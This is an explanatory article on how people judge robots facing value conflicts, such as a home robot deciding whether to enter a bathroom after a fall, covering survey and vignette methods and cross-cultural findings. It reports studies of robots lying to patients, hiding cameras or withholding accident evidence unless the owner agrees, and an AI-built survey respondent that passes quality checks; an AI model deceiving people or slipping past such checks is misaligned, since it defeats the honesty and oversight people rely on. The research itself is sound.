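# Public acceptance of robot behaviours when values conflict

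## What does it mean for a robot to face a value conflict, and for people to accept what it does?

Researchers who study public acceptance of robot behaviour examine what people think a robot should do and how they react to what it did. Their work draws on moral psychology and human–robot interaction, the study of how people deal with machines that move and act among them. They typically consider a robot that shares a building with people who have no training in handling one, such as a cleaning robot in a flat or a talking companion for someone who lives alone. Such a robot will eventually face a value conflict, a situation in which serving one thing people care about means compromising another.

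Suppose a robot in a family home hears a heavy thud behind the closed bathroom door, and then silence. The robot could knock and wait for an answer, which respects the privacy of whoever is inside. It could open the door at once, which is safest if someone is lying on the floor. It could telephone a relative, which leaves the decision to a human but takes minutes and tells the relative about something the person in the bathroom might have kept private. Or it could do nothing, which would seem callous unless the owner had ordered it never to disturb anyone in there, in which case it would be obeying. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, asked survey participants about a similar case, with a fire or a burst pipe instead of a fall.

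Each of the four actions serves a different value. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as deeply held beliefs, tied to emotion, that move people towards goals such as independence or justice. Values apply across situations, so someone who cares about privacy in the bathroom also cares about it at the doctor's. People may be unaware of their values, but these still guide their decisions, most of all when two values conflict.

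A norm is narrower than a value. It is a rule of conduct that most members of a community acknowledge and expect one another to follow. For example, "knock before you enter a bathroom" is a norm that protects the value of privacy and also serves courtesy. Researchers do not always distinguish the two terms. Li and colleagues call safety, privacy and honesty "norms", while most other writers would call them values.

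A value conflict is a situation in which no available action serves all the values at stake, so the robot must favour one over another. Abbo and colleagues add that a robot can pursue opposed values over time, though generally not within a single action. At the bathroom door, for example, a robot can knock, call out and wait a minute to respect the person's privacy, then go in to check that they are safe. But the delay could be dangerous if the person has stopped breathing.

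Philosophers say that one value "trumps" another when it always wins. James Griffin's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is that the smallest amount of the first value is worth more than any amount of the second. A robot for which safety trumped privacy would only have to apply a ranking, but it would be unbearable to live with. It would burst into the bathroom at the sound of a dropped shampoo bottle, since even a tiny chance of injury would outweigh any embarrassment.

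Not every value conflict is a moral dilemma in the strict sense, where the agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. If the silence behind the door goes on long enough, opening it may be right, all things considered, even though the person inside loses privacy.

### Conflicts that a better robot would remove

Some apparent conflicts come from what the robot does not know or cannot do. The robot in the hallway has heard a thud but cannot tell whether a person or a laundry basket fell. If it can speak, it can call "Are you all right?" through the door, and a cheerful reply resolves the conflict with almost no burden on anyone.

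One way to test whether a conflict is real is to imagine that the robot has all the facts and skills it could need, and check whether the values still favour different actions. Often they do. Suppose the person inside is conscious, has hit her head, and clearly says that nobody may come in. The robot now knows nearly everything that matters, but the conflict is sharper than before, because protecting her safety may mean overriding her privacy and her right to decide for herself.

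How hard a value conflict is to resolve depends partly on earlier choices. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article about governments rather than robots, argues that some dilemmas have an inventive solution and that many others arise only because someone made a bad decision earlier. Likewise, a family that decides in advance what the robot should do after a fall makes the choice easier when one happens.

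Better equipment creates a privacy problem, though. A sensor that can tell a fallen person from a fallen basket has to monitor the bathroom all day. Abbo and colleagues classify this worry under "intimacy": a robot's constant presence in private rooms can make people feel observed, and they may begin to act as if they were being watched even when the robot is not monitoring anything. The conflict remains, but the designer has had to resolve it in place of the robot, by accepting less privacy every day in exchange for certainty in a rare emergency.

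### Where lists of values come from

Eight values recur in studies of what people want from robots: safety, privacy, autonomy, obedience, honesty, loyalty, efficiency and courtesy. Researchers have mostly assembled such lists from earlier writing and expert opinion, and no survey of the public produced this one. Abbo and colleagues give the fullest account of the process for their HRI Value Compass, a web tool that helps robot designers notice which values a planned robot might affect.

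The team began with a literature review, searching four databases for work published between 2006 and 2023 on social robots and ethics in care, education and the home. The search returned 2,079 records, of which 43 papers passed the screening, 24 of them on healthcare. Two reviewers copied out 235 relevant passages and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values. The team then invited fourteen experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology to discuss the result. Six took part, in two online sessions of about two hours each.

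The experts made many changes, such as replacing "honour" with "dignity", and "equality" (treating everyone the same) with "equity" (treating people according to their circumstances). They also separated autonomy from agency, which people conflate in ordinary speech. In the final list, "autonomy" means freedom to think and decide without outside influence, while "agency" covers physical freedom, including freedom from a robot that holds or forces a person. The list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, autonomy, connectedness, dignity, equity, privacy, virtue and welfare.

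Set beside the eight values that recur in studies of the public, the overlap is only partial.

| Value | Meaning for a robot | Place in the HRI Value Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping people from injury | A topic under welfare |
| Privacy | Staying out of private rooms and private information | A value with five topics, more than any other |
| Autonomy | Leaving people to decide for themselves | Divided between autonomy and agency |
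| Obedience | Carrying out orders | No entry; the nearest is "control", under agency |
| Honesty | Telling the truth | Divided between dignity (no lying or tricking) and privacy (openness about monitoring) |
| Loyalty | Putting the owner's interests first | No entry |
| Efficiency | Finishing the task quickly and well | No entry |
| Courtesy | Keeping to ordinary manners | No entry |

The gaps probably arose because Abbo and colleagues looked for what might go well or badly for the person using a robot, and obedience or efficiency is more a quality of a good servant than a benefit or harm to the user. They also excluded passages about hard moral dilemmas as outside their scope. They coded one of the 43 papers, a 2019 home-robot study by Li and colleagues, as "dilemma" and drew no value from it. That study is almost certainly the survey with the bathroom scenario. The survey's ten-norm list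 has the opposite gap, since it covers obedience, loyalty and efficiency but has no entry for autonomy. Anyone using only one list would miss conflicts that are obvious from the other.

Neither list shows what the public cares about most. Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that their sources and experts were mainly Western and that they consulted no children, parents or carers at this stage. They recruited 46 researchers to try the tool, and 20 finished the trial. Those 20 agreed fairly strongly that it had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed (4.05 on a five-point scale), but they were lukewarm about using it again (2.90).

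### Conflicts between people

One person can hold several values that conflict, but a robot usually has several people around it, and many apparent conflicts between values are conflicts between these people. The owner is the person who bought the robot or has authority over it. The user is whoever is currently dealing with it. In care settings, the user is often a patient, someone whose body or treatment the robot's action affects. A bystander is near the robot without having agreed to be. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it, such as a hospital or a monitoring company.

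The fall in the bathroom can involve all of them. Perhaps a daughter in another city owns the robot and wants to hear about every stumble, but her father, who lives with it, doesn't want her to be told. The care company that receives the alarm has its own reasons to be cautious. The person who fell may be a neighbour who came for coffee and did not know the robot in the hallway was listening. Safety and privacy are both at stake, and the practical question is whose safety and privacy to protect and whose wishes the robot should follow.

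Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel (2023), in *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics*, use the term "stakeholder values" and count organisations as well as individuals among those who hold them. The experts whom Abbo and colleagues consulted doubted whether nursing-home residents can always give informed consent to a robot's data collection, and feared that care homes' data might end up with insurance companies.

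When asked, members of the public quickly see the problem of divided authority. Abbo and Belpaeme (2023), in *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, ran focus groups with 17 volunteers from northern Italy, who designed twelve imaginary home robots and then considered whom each should obey if orders clashed. For nine of the designs, participants wanted an administrator or owner in charge. Four designs allowed other users to be given permission for particular actions, and for two, the designers expected the robot to work out whom to obey from the family hierarchy. Two groups proposed that the robot should freeze rather than choose.

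A robot that freezes outside the bathroom leaves the fallen person on the floor, so freezing is less neutral than it sounds. One participant had a better idea, that the robot should ask for reasons. If one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, the robot asks why, learns that the second person wants another glass of water, and can then decide. The sample was small and nobody in it was over 29, so these answers are best read as a range of possible solutions. They are weak evidence of what people in general prefer, and even weaker evidence of what older people would want.

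### Approving of an act, wanting the robot, using it

In this literature, "acceptance" can mean at least three things. Acceptability is a person's judgement that a robot's behaviour is right or permissible in a specific situation. Acceptance in the narrower sense is a person's willingness to have, buy or use the robot. Actual use is whether the owner relies on the robot or leaves it switched off once they have it.

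A person can approve of a robot's action without wanting the robot. A man who reads the bathroom story in a survey might give "open the door at once" the highest possible rating because a person on the floor needs help. He might still refuse to buy such a robot, because a machine that can hear a fall through a door can also hear everything else. His answers are consistent, since he rated the action on the assumption that the robot was already there, and buying it would mean choosing to have it there. With this difference in mind, Li and colleagues had participants rate each possible action on a scale from 1 to 7, and asked two separate questions about accepting and purchasing the robot only after all the scenarios.

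People can also use a robot without approving of it. If a hospital installs a robot that its patients never asked for, they will still use it because it brings their medicine. Schmiedel and colleagues note that companies, health facilities and public institutions have deployed social robots, but that these robots have still not found a lasting place in society at large. Sales and deployment figures are therefore poor evidence that people approve of what the robots do. Only observation can show how closely people's behaviour with real robots matches their survey answers.

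"Acceptability" is also ambiguous. Survey researchers use it to describe people's opinions. Taebi (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, writes about risky technologies in general and uses "ethical acceptability" for what stands up to moral analysis, regardless of public opinion. He warns that policymakers who look only at social acceptance can overlook important ethical questions, particularly where the risks cross borders or fall on later generations. For example, a large majority may be wrong to find it acceptable for a robot to read a confused patient's letters aloud to the family.

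### Judging before the act and judging after it

A question about what the robot does at the bathroom door can call for a norm judgement or a blame judgement, depending on when it is asked. A norm judgement is about what an agent should, may or must not do, such as whether the robot should go in, and can be made before the agent acts. A blame judgement comes after the action and is about how far the agent is at fault. The man's daughter asks for a blame judgement if the robot knocked and waited, he lay on the tiles for an hour, and she wants to know how much of the fault is the robot's.

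In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology of the subject, Malle (2021) argues that people use different information for norm judgements and for blame. A norm judgement is mostly about the action itself, and people use it to teach, warn or persuade. Blame also depends on whether the agent caused the outcome, whether it acted on purpose, what its reasons were, and whether it could and should have prevented the harm. This is why people can blame an agent for an accident, whereas norm judgements usually concern intentional actions, and why blame shifts more with the outcome. For example, the same minute of waiting seems polite if the man behind the door turns out to have dropped a basket.

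People can judge the same act differently depending on when they are asked and how the question is worded. Malle describes an experiment with the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. When asked beforehand whether diverting the train was permissible, 65 per cent of participants said yes, which suggests that about 35 per cent would condemn the act. But among participants who learned that the person had diverted the train, 49 per cent called the act morally wrong. Asking people what they themselves would do produces another pattern, because the question is about a decision rather than a rule.

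Malle also cites studies in which how much people blamed the agent depended on whether it was a human or a machine, but their judgements of what it should do did not. How much people blame a robot is therefore weak evidence of what they want it to do next time.

Two studies cast doubt on the separation. O'Hara and colleagues, in a 2010 study that Malle discusses, found that people gave very similar ratings whether asked how wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy an act was, and a later study by Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found no average differences either. Malle replies that these studies asked only about acts already performed, which may push people to treat every question as one about fault, and that they used rating scales although people tend to regard permission as a yes-or-no matter. His reply is plausible but remains a conjecture because, by his own account, nobody had yet run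 the full comparison of permission and wrongness, before and after the act and in both answer formats.

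## How do researchers find out what people think a robot should do?

The easiest way to find out whether people want a robot to do something, such as open a bathroom door, is to post the question on a website and count the votes. The Open Roboethics initiative, for example, ran polls that any reader could answer. Such polls cost almost nothing, and readers' comments may contain reasons the organisers had not thought of. But people who read about robots and choose to vote probably like robots more than other people do, and collecting more votes from them does not make the sample more representative. These polls can therefore show that people disagree, but not how common each view is.

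Researchers use attitude questionnaires to ask how far people agree with general statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if a robot looked after my parents". If they survey a random sample of a country's population, they can estimate how common an attitude is and whether it has changed since the last survey. They learn little about value conflicts, though, because someone can agree strongly both that robots should keep people safe and that robots should respect privacy. Many respondents also have no experience with robots. *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 survey in which 85 per cent of EU citizens had never used a robot at home or at work.

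In focus groups and interviews, participants can name the conflicts and solutions themselves. The idea of a robot that asks for reasons came up in Abbo and Belpaeme's groups, and a questionnaire would probably not have included it. However, the samples are small, and one confident speaker can sway a whole group. These methods are most useful while researchers are still deciding which options and details to test.

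### A factorial vignette study, step by step

To find out which detail of a situation changes people's minds, researchers mostly use vignettes, because the methods above don't isolate it. Vignettes are short descriptions of an imagined situation that participants read, hear or watch and then judge. In a factorial vignette study, researchers vary details systematically and assign the versions to participants at random.

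This example and its numbers are invented. Participants read about an older man who has fallen in his bathroom while a robot waits in the hallway. Three details vary. The man either has bruised his elbow or is bleeding from the head, and the text makes clear that the robot knows which. The robot belongs either to him or to his daughter. He has either said nothing or called out "stay out". These details combine to make eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). Four hundred people each read one version, with 50 people per version, and all answer the question "How acceptable would it be for the robot to go in?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

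A computer picks each participant's version by chance, so people who care a great deal about privacy are spread across the eight groups. Any large difference between the groups' answers therefore probably comes from the text. How the researchers recruited the 400 people, not random assignment, determines whether they are typical of the public.

The eight average ratings, or cell means, are as follows.

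| Injury | Robot's owner | He says nothing | He says "stay out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised elbow | The man | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Bruised elbow | His daughter | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Bleeding head | The man | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Bleeding head | His daughter | 6.4 | 5.2 |

A main effect is the difference a factor makes, averaged over all the others. The four "bruised elbow" cells average (4.6 + 2.2 + 4.8 + 2.4) ÷ 4 = 3.5, and the four "bleeding head" cells average (6.2 + 5.0 + 6.4 + 5.2) ÷ 4 = 5.7, so the main effect of severity is 2.2 points. For the instruction, the averages are 5.5 when he says nothing and 3.7 when he says "stay out", a drop of 1.8. Ownership makes a difference of only 0.2, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

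In an interaction effect, the influence of one factor depends on the level of another. When the man has a bruised elbow, telling the robot to stay out lowers the average rating from 4.7 to 2.3, a drop of 2.4. When he is bleeding from the head, it lowers the rating from 6.3 to 5.1, a drop of 1.2. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, 1.2 points. Participants still give weight to the man's refusal when he is badly hurt, but only half as much. The main effect of 1.8 is the average of the two drops, so it is too low for the bruised elbow and too high for the head injury.

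Researchers usually report the size of such effects as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors. Suppose the ratings within each version have a standard deviation of 1.5, or a variance of 2.25. With 400 participants and eight means, the unexplained sum of squares is (400 − 8) × 2.25 = 882. Severity moves each group 1.1 points above or below the overall mean of 4.6, which contributes 400 × 1.1² = 484. Partial eta squared for severity is therefore 484 ÷ (484 + 882), or about 0.35. The interaction moves each group 0.3 points from the mean expected from the main effects alone, which contributes 400 × 0.3² = 36 and gives a partial eta squared of 36 ÷ (36 + 882), or about 0.04. The value for ownership is below 0.01.

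These numbers depend heavily on the versions the researchers chose to write. If they had compared a bruised elbow with a bruised knee, severity would have had almost no effect. A study that paired a severe injury with a mild refusal could find a large effect of severity and a small effect of the man's instruction even if people did not value safety above autonomy.

Chita-Tegmark, Ackerman and Scheutz (2019), in *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes*, ran a simpler study of this kind with real participants. In their vignette, a health worker asks a patient's robot for a progress report. The patient-centred version focuses on the patient's needs and choices, and the other on how closely the patient followed the treatment plan. Of the 199 people who finished, the team excluded 11 who failed a reading check, leaving 95 who read the patient-centred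 report and 93 who read the other. The patient-centred group rated the robot as more emotionally intelligent and thought better of the patient.

That study used a between-subjects design, in which each participant reads one version. In a within-subjects design, each participant judges several versions. This needs fewer people and cancels out any individual's habit of giving high or low ratings, but participants can see what is changing and may try to be consistent. In *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (Wasielewska, 2021), 40 Polish students judged three stories about robots and then the same three about humans. The total scores out of 15 were almost equal, at 7.88 for robots and 8.05 for humans, and some students said they had simply repeated their answers. They might have answered differently if they had never seen the robot stories. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising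 the order or by comparing only the first story each person reads.

### Choosing between options and between whole robots

Participants can rate each possible action separately, as in the home-robot survey by Li and colleagues, or they can choose one. The two formats can produce different winners from the same opinions. Suppose 55 people out of 100 would give "go in at once" a 6 and "knock and wait" a 5, while the other 45 would give going in a 1 and knocking a 6. If they have to choose, going in wins by 55 votes to 45. If they rate both, knocking wins by an average of 5.45 to 3.75, because the minority strongly dislikes going in. A forced choice records only each person's first preference. Ratings also show how acceptable people find the other actions, which may make them more useful for a robot that a whole family has to share. Some researchers also time the answers, as in experiments with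 the humanoid robot iCub, assuming that people take longer over harder choices.

A conjoint design extends the forced choice to robots that differ in several features at once. Participants might choose between a robot that goes in as soon as it hears a thud, listens all day and reports every fall to the daughter, and one that knocks first, listens only at night and reports to nobody. They then choose from perhaps ten more pairs. A computer sets every feature of every robot at random. Researchers can then compare how often people chose robots with different features. If people chose 42 per cent of the robots that reported to the daughter and 58 per cent of those that reported to nobody, reporting to her lowers a robot's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over everything else that varied.

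Conjoint designs can test many features with fairly few people, and they make it hard for participants to approve of everything. But the averages are easy to misread. If 40 per cent of participants reject every robot that reports to the daughter, and 60 per cent mildly prefer reporting but usually decide on other grounds, reporting will look unpopular on average even though most people favour it. Drawing features at random also produces some robots that make no sense, such as one that listens to everything but never reports anything.

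### How the question changes the answer

More than one action can be permissible, so a person can say without contradiction that the robot may go in and that it may wait. When researchers ask what the robot should do, they are asking which action it ought to take. If 80 per cent of a sample call going in permissible, fewer may want the robot to do it.

The point of view also matters. A vignette can place the reader on the bathroom floor, in the daughter's office or outside the scene. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) deliberately asked what a driverless car should do rather than what participants would do themselves. They wanted an impartial view, so they also avoided virtual reality, which would have put participants in the place of a driver or pedestrian. An impartial view seems sensible for rules of the road, which bind everyone,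 but less obviously so for the bathroom, where the person on the floor is the one whose privacy and safety are at stake.

Researchers also have to decide whether to reveal how the story ends. Blame changes with the outcome, so researchers who want to know what people think the robot should do have to stop the story before the outcome.

### Video, virtual reality and live robots

Readers of a written vignette have to imagine the robot's voice, size and speed, while a video shows these to everyone in the same way. *M2HRI* (2026), a study of robots with different personalities, used recordings so that its 105 online participants could all watch identical scenes, because a live robot's movements and timing vary from one session to the next. Video can also show conduct that researchers could not ethically ask of participants. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) staged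 its scenes with actors' scripts to avoid making participants request something they thought immoral.

Filming scenarios takes more work than writing them, but researchers can still use a factorial design. *Designing for Difference* (2025) used 28 videos that crossed types of robot behaviour with four human characteristics. The videos show a person and a "robot" unpacking shopping together in a kitchen. Viewers knew that the robot was a human in a full-body suit. The suit made the study practical, but people may forgive a clumsy handover more readily if they can see a human body making it.

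Viewers of a video watch someone else deal with the robot, and that person may not react as they would. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), in which a four-legged robot needs somebody to open a door, therefore asked viewers whether the person on screen had responded as they would have. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) limited its animations to scenes that needed no interaction, citing a finding that babies happily interact with their mothers over live video but become distressed at a recording, which cannot respond to them.

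Virtual reality can place participants in a life-size scene, such as a hallway outside a bathroom, and let them look around. Only live studies let researchers observe how people behave around an actual robot, with its motor noise, physical bulk and potential to do something unexpected. But live studies are slow and usually involve one robot in one building, and researchers can't stage a real head injury to see whether participants approve of a robot's rescue.

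Mara and colleagues tested whether the format in which people see a robot affects their response to it. At a museum in Austria, 119 people watched the same conversation between an actor and a child-sized humanoid robot, either live, in a virtual-reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The live robot felt much more immediate than the one on the ordinary screen (4.88 against 3.43 on a seven-point scale; partial eta squared for format was 0.16). There was no significant difference between formats in how eerie or likable the robot seemed or in whether people would buy one (partial eta squared for buying was 0.02). With about 30 people per format, the study could detect only medium or large effects, so it may have missed small ones.

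In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) asked people how much of a mind they thought a small humanoid robot had. Online, people gave higher ratings when a picture of the robot came with a description that made it seem more capable, or when a video showed it behaving sociably. Both effects were large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Neither appeared when the team combined the description and the behaviour in an experiment with the real robot. They tentatively suggest that a text or clip shows only one part of an encounter, while a person facing the robot notices everything else about it too.

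In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) had 160 people either take part in an encounter with a mobile robot or watch one on video. The encounters took place in a real laboratory or a simulated copy of it. Perceptions of the robot differed between the real and simulated settings, and between people who took part and people who watched. However, the team used flyers and word of mouth to recruit the people who met the real robot and recruited everyone else online, so some of the differences may come from the people recruited rather than the format.

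Newer studies suggest that people's practical judgements of a robot change less than their social ones when they meet it in person rather than online. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), a robot talked people through a repair, and the researchers compared the results with an earlier online version. People found the robot about equally helpful in both, but ratings of trust and competence were lower in person (4.87, against 5.74 online). Seeing a robot in person does not always lower people's opinion of it. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), changes in how a robot arm moved altered people's impressions of its intelligence and liveliness in person but not on video. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) summarises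 recent meta-analyses and describes the differences between online and in-person results as subtle and dependent on context.

These comparisons mostly concern impressions of a robot, such as trust or likability. Gros and colleagues studied something closer to a value conflict. They described traffic dilemmas to 204 students, using drawings for about half of them and 3D animations for the rest, and asked how relevant various considerations were to the car's decision. In low-risk scenes, the drawing group rated the relevance of avoiding damage to the car at 3.8 out of 5 and that of physical harm to people at 3.6, while the animation group rated them at 3.1 and 3.8. The animation group was also more likely to overestimate the danger in these scenes, correctly classing them as low-risk in 50 per cent of answers, compared with 60 per cent in the drawing group. The team studied the two groups about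 a year apart and did not assign people at random, so the format may not fully explain these differences. Still, people might well be more likely to say a robot should open a door if they see a film of a heavy fall than if they read "the robot hears a thud".

### Problems in the scenario

The most common flaw is a scenario that mixes several values. One of Wasielewska's stories was meant to test whether a robot may protect its own existence. In it, a military robot looking for a lost backpack of missile parts abandons the search because enemy guards are near. Most of the students approved, but their explanations were about the enemy capturing and reprogramming the robot. Because they were judging a military risk, their ratings are little help in understanding whether they think a robot has a right to save itself.

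Sometimes the scenarios being compared differ in more than one way. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* describes a study in which Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people to each judge one of three deceptions. A care robot lied to a patient with Alzheimer's disease, a cleaning robot concealed a camera, and a shop robot pretended to feel pain. Each kind of deception appeared in only one setting, so some of the apparent tolerance for one kind of lie could be tolerance for lies in care. Testing every deception in every setting would separate the two, but it would need nine scenarios instead of three. An easier safeguard is to ask people to explain their answers, which revealed the problem in Wasielewska's study.

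Other scenarios give the robot abilities that no robot has. Participants in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) imagined a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. That is a fair way to study what people think robots are owed, but it provides little evidence about what they would accept from a hallway robot that cannot tell people from objects. For practical questions, the vignette should state what the robot can detect and how often it is wrong, because it is far easier to approve of a robot that enters bathrooms only when someone has fallen than of one that enters by mistake three times for every real fall.

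If the text does not describe the robot, participants imagine their own. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues deliberately did not specify its appearance. When interviewers asked care professionals what the word "robot" brought to mind, those who thought of real machines most often mentioned a vacuum cleaner, according to *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (2022). One reader of the bathroom story may therefore picture a robot vacuum cleaner and another a robot nurse.

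A picture of the robot can change people's moral judgement. In a University of Helsinki study described in Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people judged the same decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a traditional-looking robot or a human did. The robot's appearance can also change the reasons people give. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) examined reactions to people mistreating robots. Participants discussed property when the robot looked like a spider, but compared the act to torturing an animal when the robot looked like an animal. Showing everyone the same photograph removes differences in how readers imagine the robot, but the result then holds only for that robot, so it is better to test two or three designs.

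Translation adds another difficulty because "should", "may" and "acceptable" do not have exact equivalents in every language, and a slightly stronger word for "should" can produce what looks like a cultural difference. To catch this, researchers often have a second translator put the text back into the original language. Back-translation does not correct for response style, the tendency of some groups to use the ends of a scale and of others to stay near the middle. If people in one country rate going in at 6 and knocking at 4, and people in another rate them at 5 and 4, the second group may just be less willing to use the ends of the scale. Comparing how people rank the options is safer than comparing raw averages, and forced choices avoid the scale altogether.

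Researchers often write one or two scenarios and then draw conclusions about "safety" or "privacy" in general, but even a thousand people's judgements of one bathroom scenario are evidence only about that scenario. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their experiment with robots that helped with weight loss, learning and job training. The effects held among 254 further participants, although the new stories closely followed the structure of the first. A stronger design would use many different scenarios and treat them, like the participants, as a sample from a larger population.

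### Who answers, and whether the result holds up

Most vignette studies recruit through paid online platforms. These reach a wider range of ages than a university campus, but their members choose to do surveys for money, and some hardly read them. In the online video experiment by Wallkötter and colleagues, 170 of 232 participants failed an attention check. The remaining 62 could still be used to compare two videos, but they were a poor sample for generalising about the public.

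Attention checks may also be losing their value. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard quality checks over 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that monitors its members over time, and that nobody has shown substantial contamination of real panels. One of them works for Prolific, which is such a platform, and another used to advise it, but their distinction is fair. Until someone measures the contamination directly, it is worth repeating a surprising online study with people whose identity the researchers have checked.

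Few robot studies have been repeated so far. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, reviewed nine meta-analyses of user studies and found that samples were often tiny, with medians between 21 and 37 people in the four meta-analyses that reported one. They also describe a team that doubted its own study of 42 people and repeated it with 140, 200 and 396 participants, each time failing to reproduce most of the original results. However, *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* reports two robot experiments that gave the same results in Italy and Singapore. No one can yet state a replication rate for the field. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), an IEEE RO-MAN workshop on repeating robot studies in several laboratories, described the size of the problem as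 unknown.

Findings about interactions need more caution than main effects because they are harder to measure precisely. In the invented bathroom study, the standard error of a main effect is 0.15 points, but that of the interaction is 0.30, because the interaction compares four groups of 100 instead of two groups of 200. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many people. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) repeated published media experiments with AI-simulated participants and reports reproducing 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Replications with human participants show a similar gap. This matters for value conflicts because the most interesting claims, such as "people respect a refusal unless the injury is serious", are interactions.

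A larger sample does not remove differences between populations. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) sets out a model in which the true effect varies from one population to another. If the small effect of ownership in the bathroom example, 0.2 points, varies between populations with a standard deviation of 0.2, a new study of 400 people, with a standard error of 0.15, has a 79 per cent chance of finding even the right direction (0.2 ÷ √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.8, assuming a normal distribution). With an unlimited number of participants from one new population, the chance would rise only to 84 per cent. For the severity effect of 2.2 points, a new study would find the right direction almost every time, even with the same variation.

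## Which values do people put first in the home?

Li and colleagues give the most detailed answer for household robots. They had American and Chinese participants judge fifteen scenes from domestic life, including the bathroom emergency. They drew ten norms from earlier research on attitudes to robots and from writing on ethics: safety, privacy, efficiency, honesty, loyalty, consideration (for people's feelings), security (of sensitive information), compliance (with social rules), command (following the owner's orders) and accommodation (adapting to what people are doing).

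Each scenario set two or three of these norms against each other, and each action the robot could take represented one of them. Participants rated 39 actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Everyone read all 15 scenarios, but the details varied at random. The dinner scenario, for example, had eight versions, depending on whether a guest's allergy to an ingredient was slight or severe, whether the guests were friends or family, and whether the owner or the robot was serving the food.

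The team recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Chinese participants through a similar platform, Wjx, and paid each person $1 for a 15-minute survey. They discarded about a third of the submissions because people had not finished, had rushed or had failed an attention check, which left 301 American and 435 Chinese participants. The table below gives the participants' average ratings in the six scenarios that Li and colleagues reported, or the order of the ratings where the paper gives that instead.

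| Scenario | What the robot does | Norm | US | China | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Barges in | Safety | 5.35 | 4.56 | – |
| | Knocks before entering | Privacy | 4.32 | 4.79 | – |
| Dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupts and tells everyone | Safety | 4.49 | 3.56 | – |
| | Tells only the owner | Consideration | – | – | Highest of the three |
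| | Does nothing | Compliance | 1.66 | 4.21 | – |
| Person approaches on the robot's side of the hallway | Keeps right | Compliance | 2.65 | 3.34 | – |
| | Moves left for the person's safety | Safety | – | – | Above "keeps right" |
| | Moves left to accommodate the person | Accommodation | 5.61 | 4.64 | – |
| Someone wants an opinion on an outfit | Judges honestly | Honesty | 5.40 | 4.69 | – |
| | Judges tactfully | Consideration | 3.94 | 5.14 | – |
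| Investigator wants evidence about an accident | Always tells the truth | Honesty | – | – | 4.71 |
| | Gives evidence only if it favours the owner | Loyalty | – | – | 3.95 |
| | Gives evidence only if the owner says so | Command | – | – | 5.40 |
| Robot lacks details for a grocery order | Asks the owner | Security | 5.97 | 5.35 | – |
| | Looks in the purchase history | Efficiency | 3.72 | 4.47 | – |

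### Safety against privacy and manners

In the bathroom scenario, Americans favoured barging in over knocking by 1.03 points, while Chinese participants favoured knocking by 0.23, a gap small enough to be chance. Combining the two countries produces a near-tie, with barging in averaging 4.88 and knocking 4.60 across all 736 participants, but a sample with more Americans would have clearly favoured safety. Li and colleagues conclude from the combined scores that people valued safety and privacy equally in this scenario, and they report that preferences then shifted with the level of danger.

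The evidence for the effect of danger is stronger, because the study randomly assigned people to read about either a fire or a burst pipe. Those who read about the fire were more in favour of the robot going straight in (partial eta squared 0.10).

It is less clear that the people who preferred knocking were defending privacy. In the full wording, the robot knocks before entering, so knocking only delays its entry by a few seconds. Some participants may have approved because they would not want a robot to find them undressed, and others because knocking is good manners. Li and colleagues offer both explanations for the Chinese answers but have no way to choose between them. Asking about a robot that stayed outside until the owner invited it in would have tested privacy more directly, though participants would probably have liked that robot much less.

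At the dinner table, participants in both countries most wanted the robot to tell only the owner. The owner hasn't served the dish yet, so telling them privately is enough to protect the guest's health while avoiding embarrassment. Interrupting everyone would add awkwardness without adding much protection. The preference therefore doesn't show that participants cared more about embarrassment than about the guest's health.

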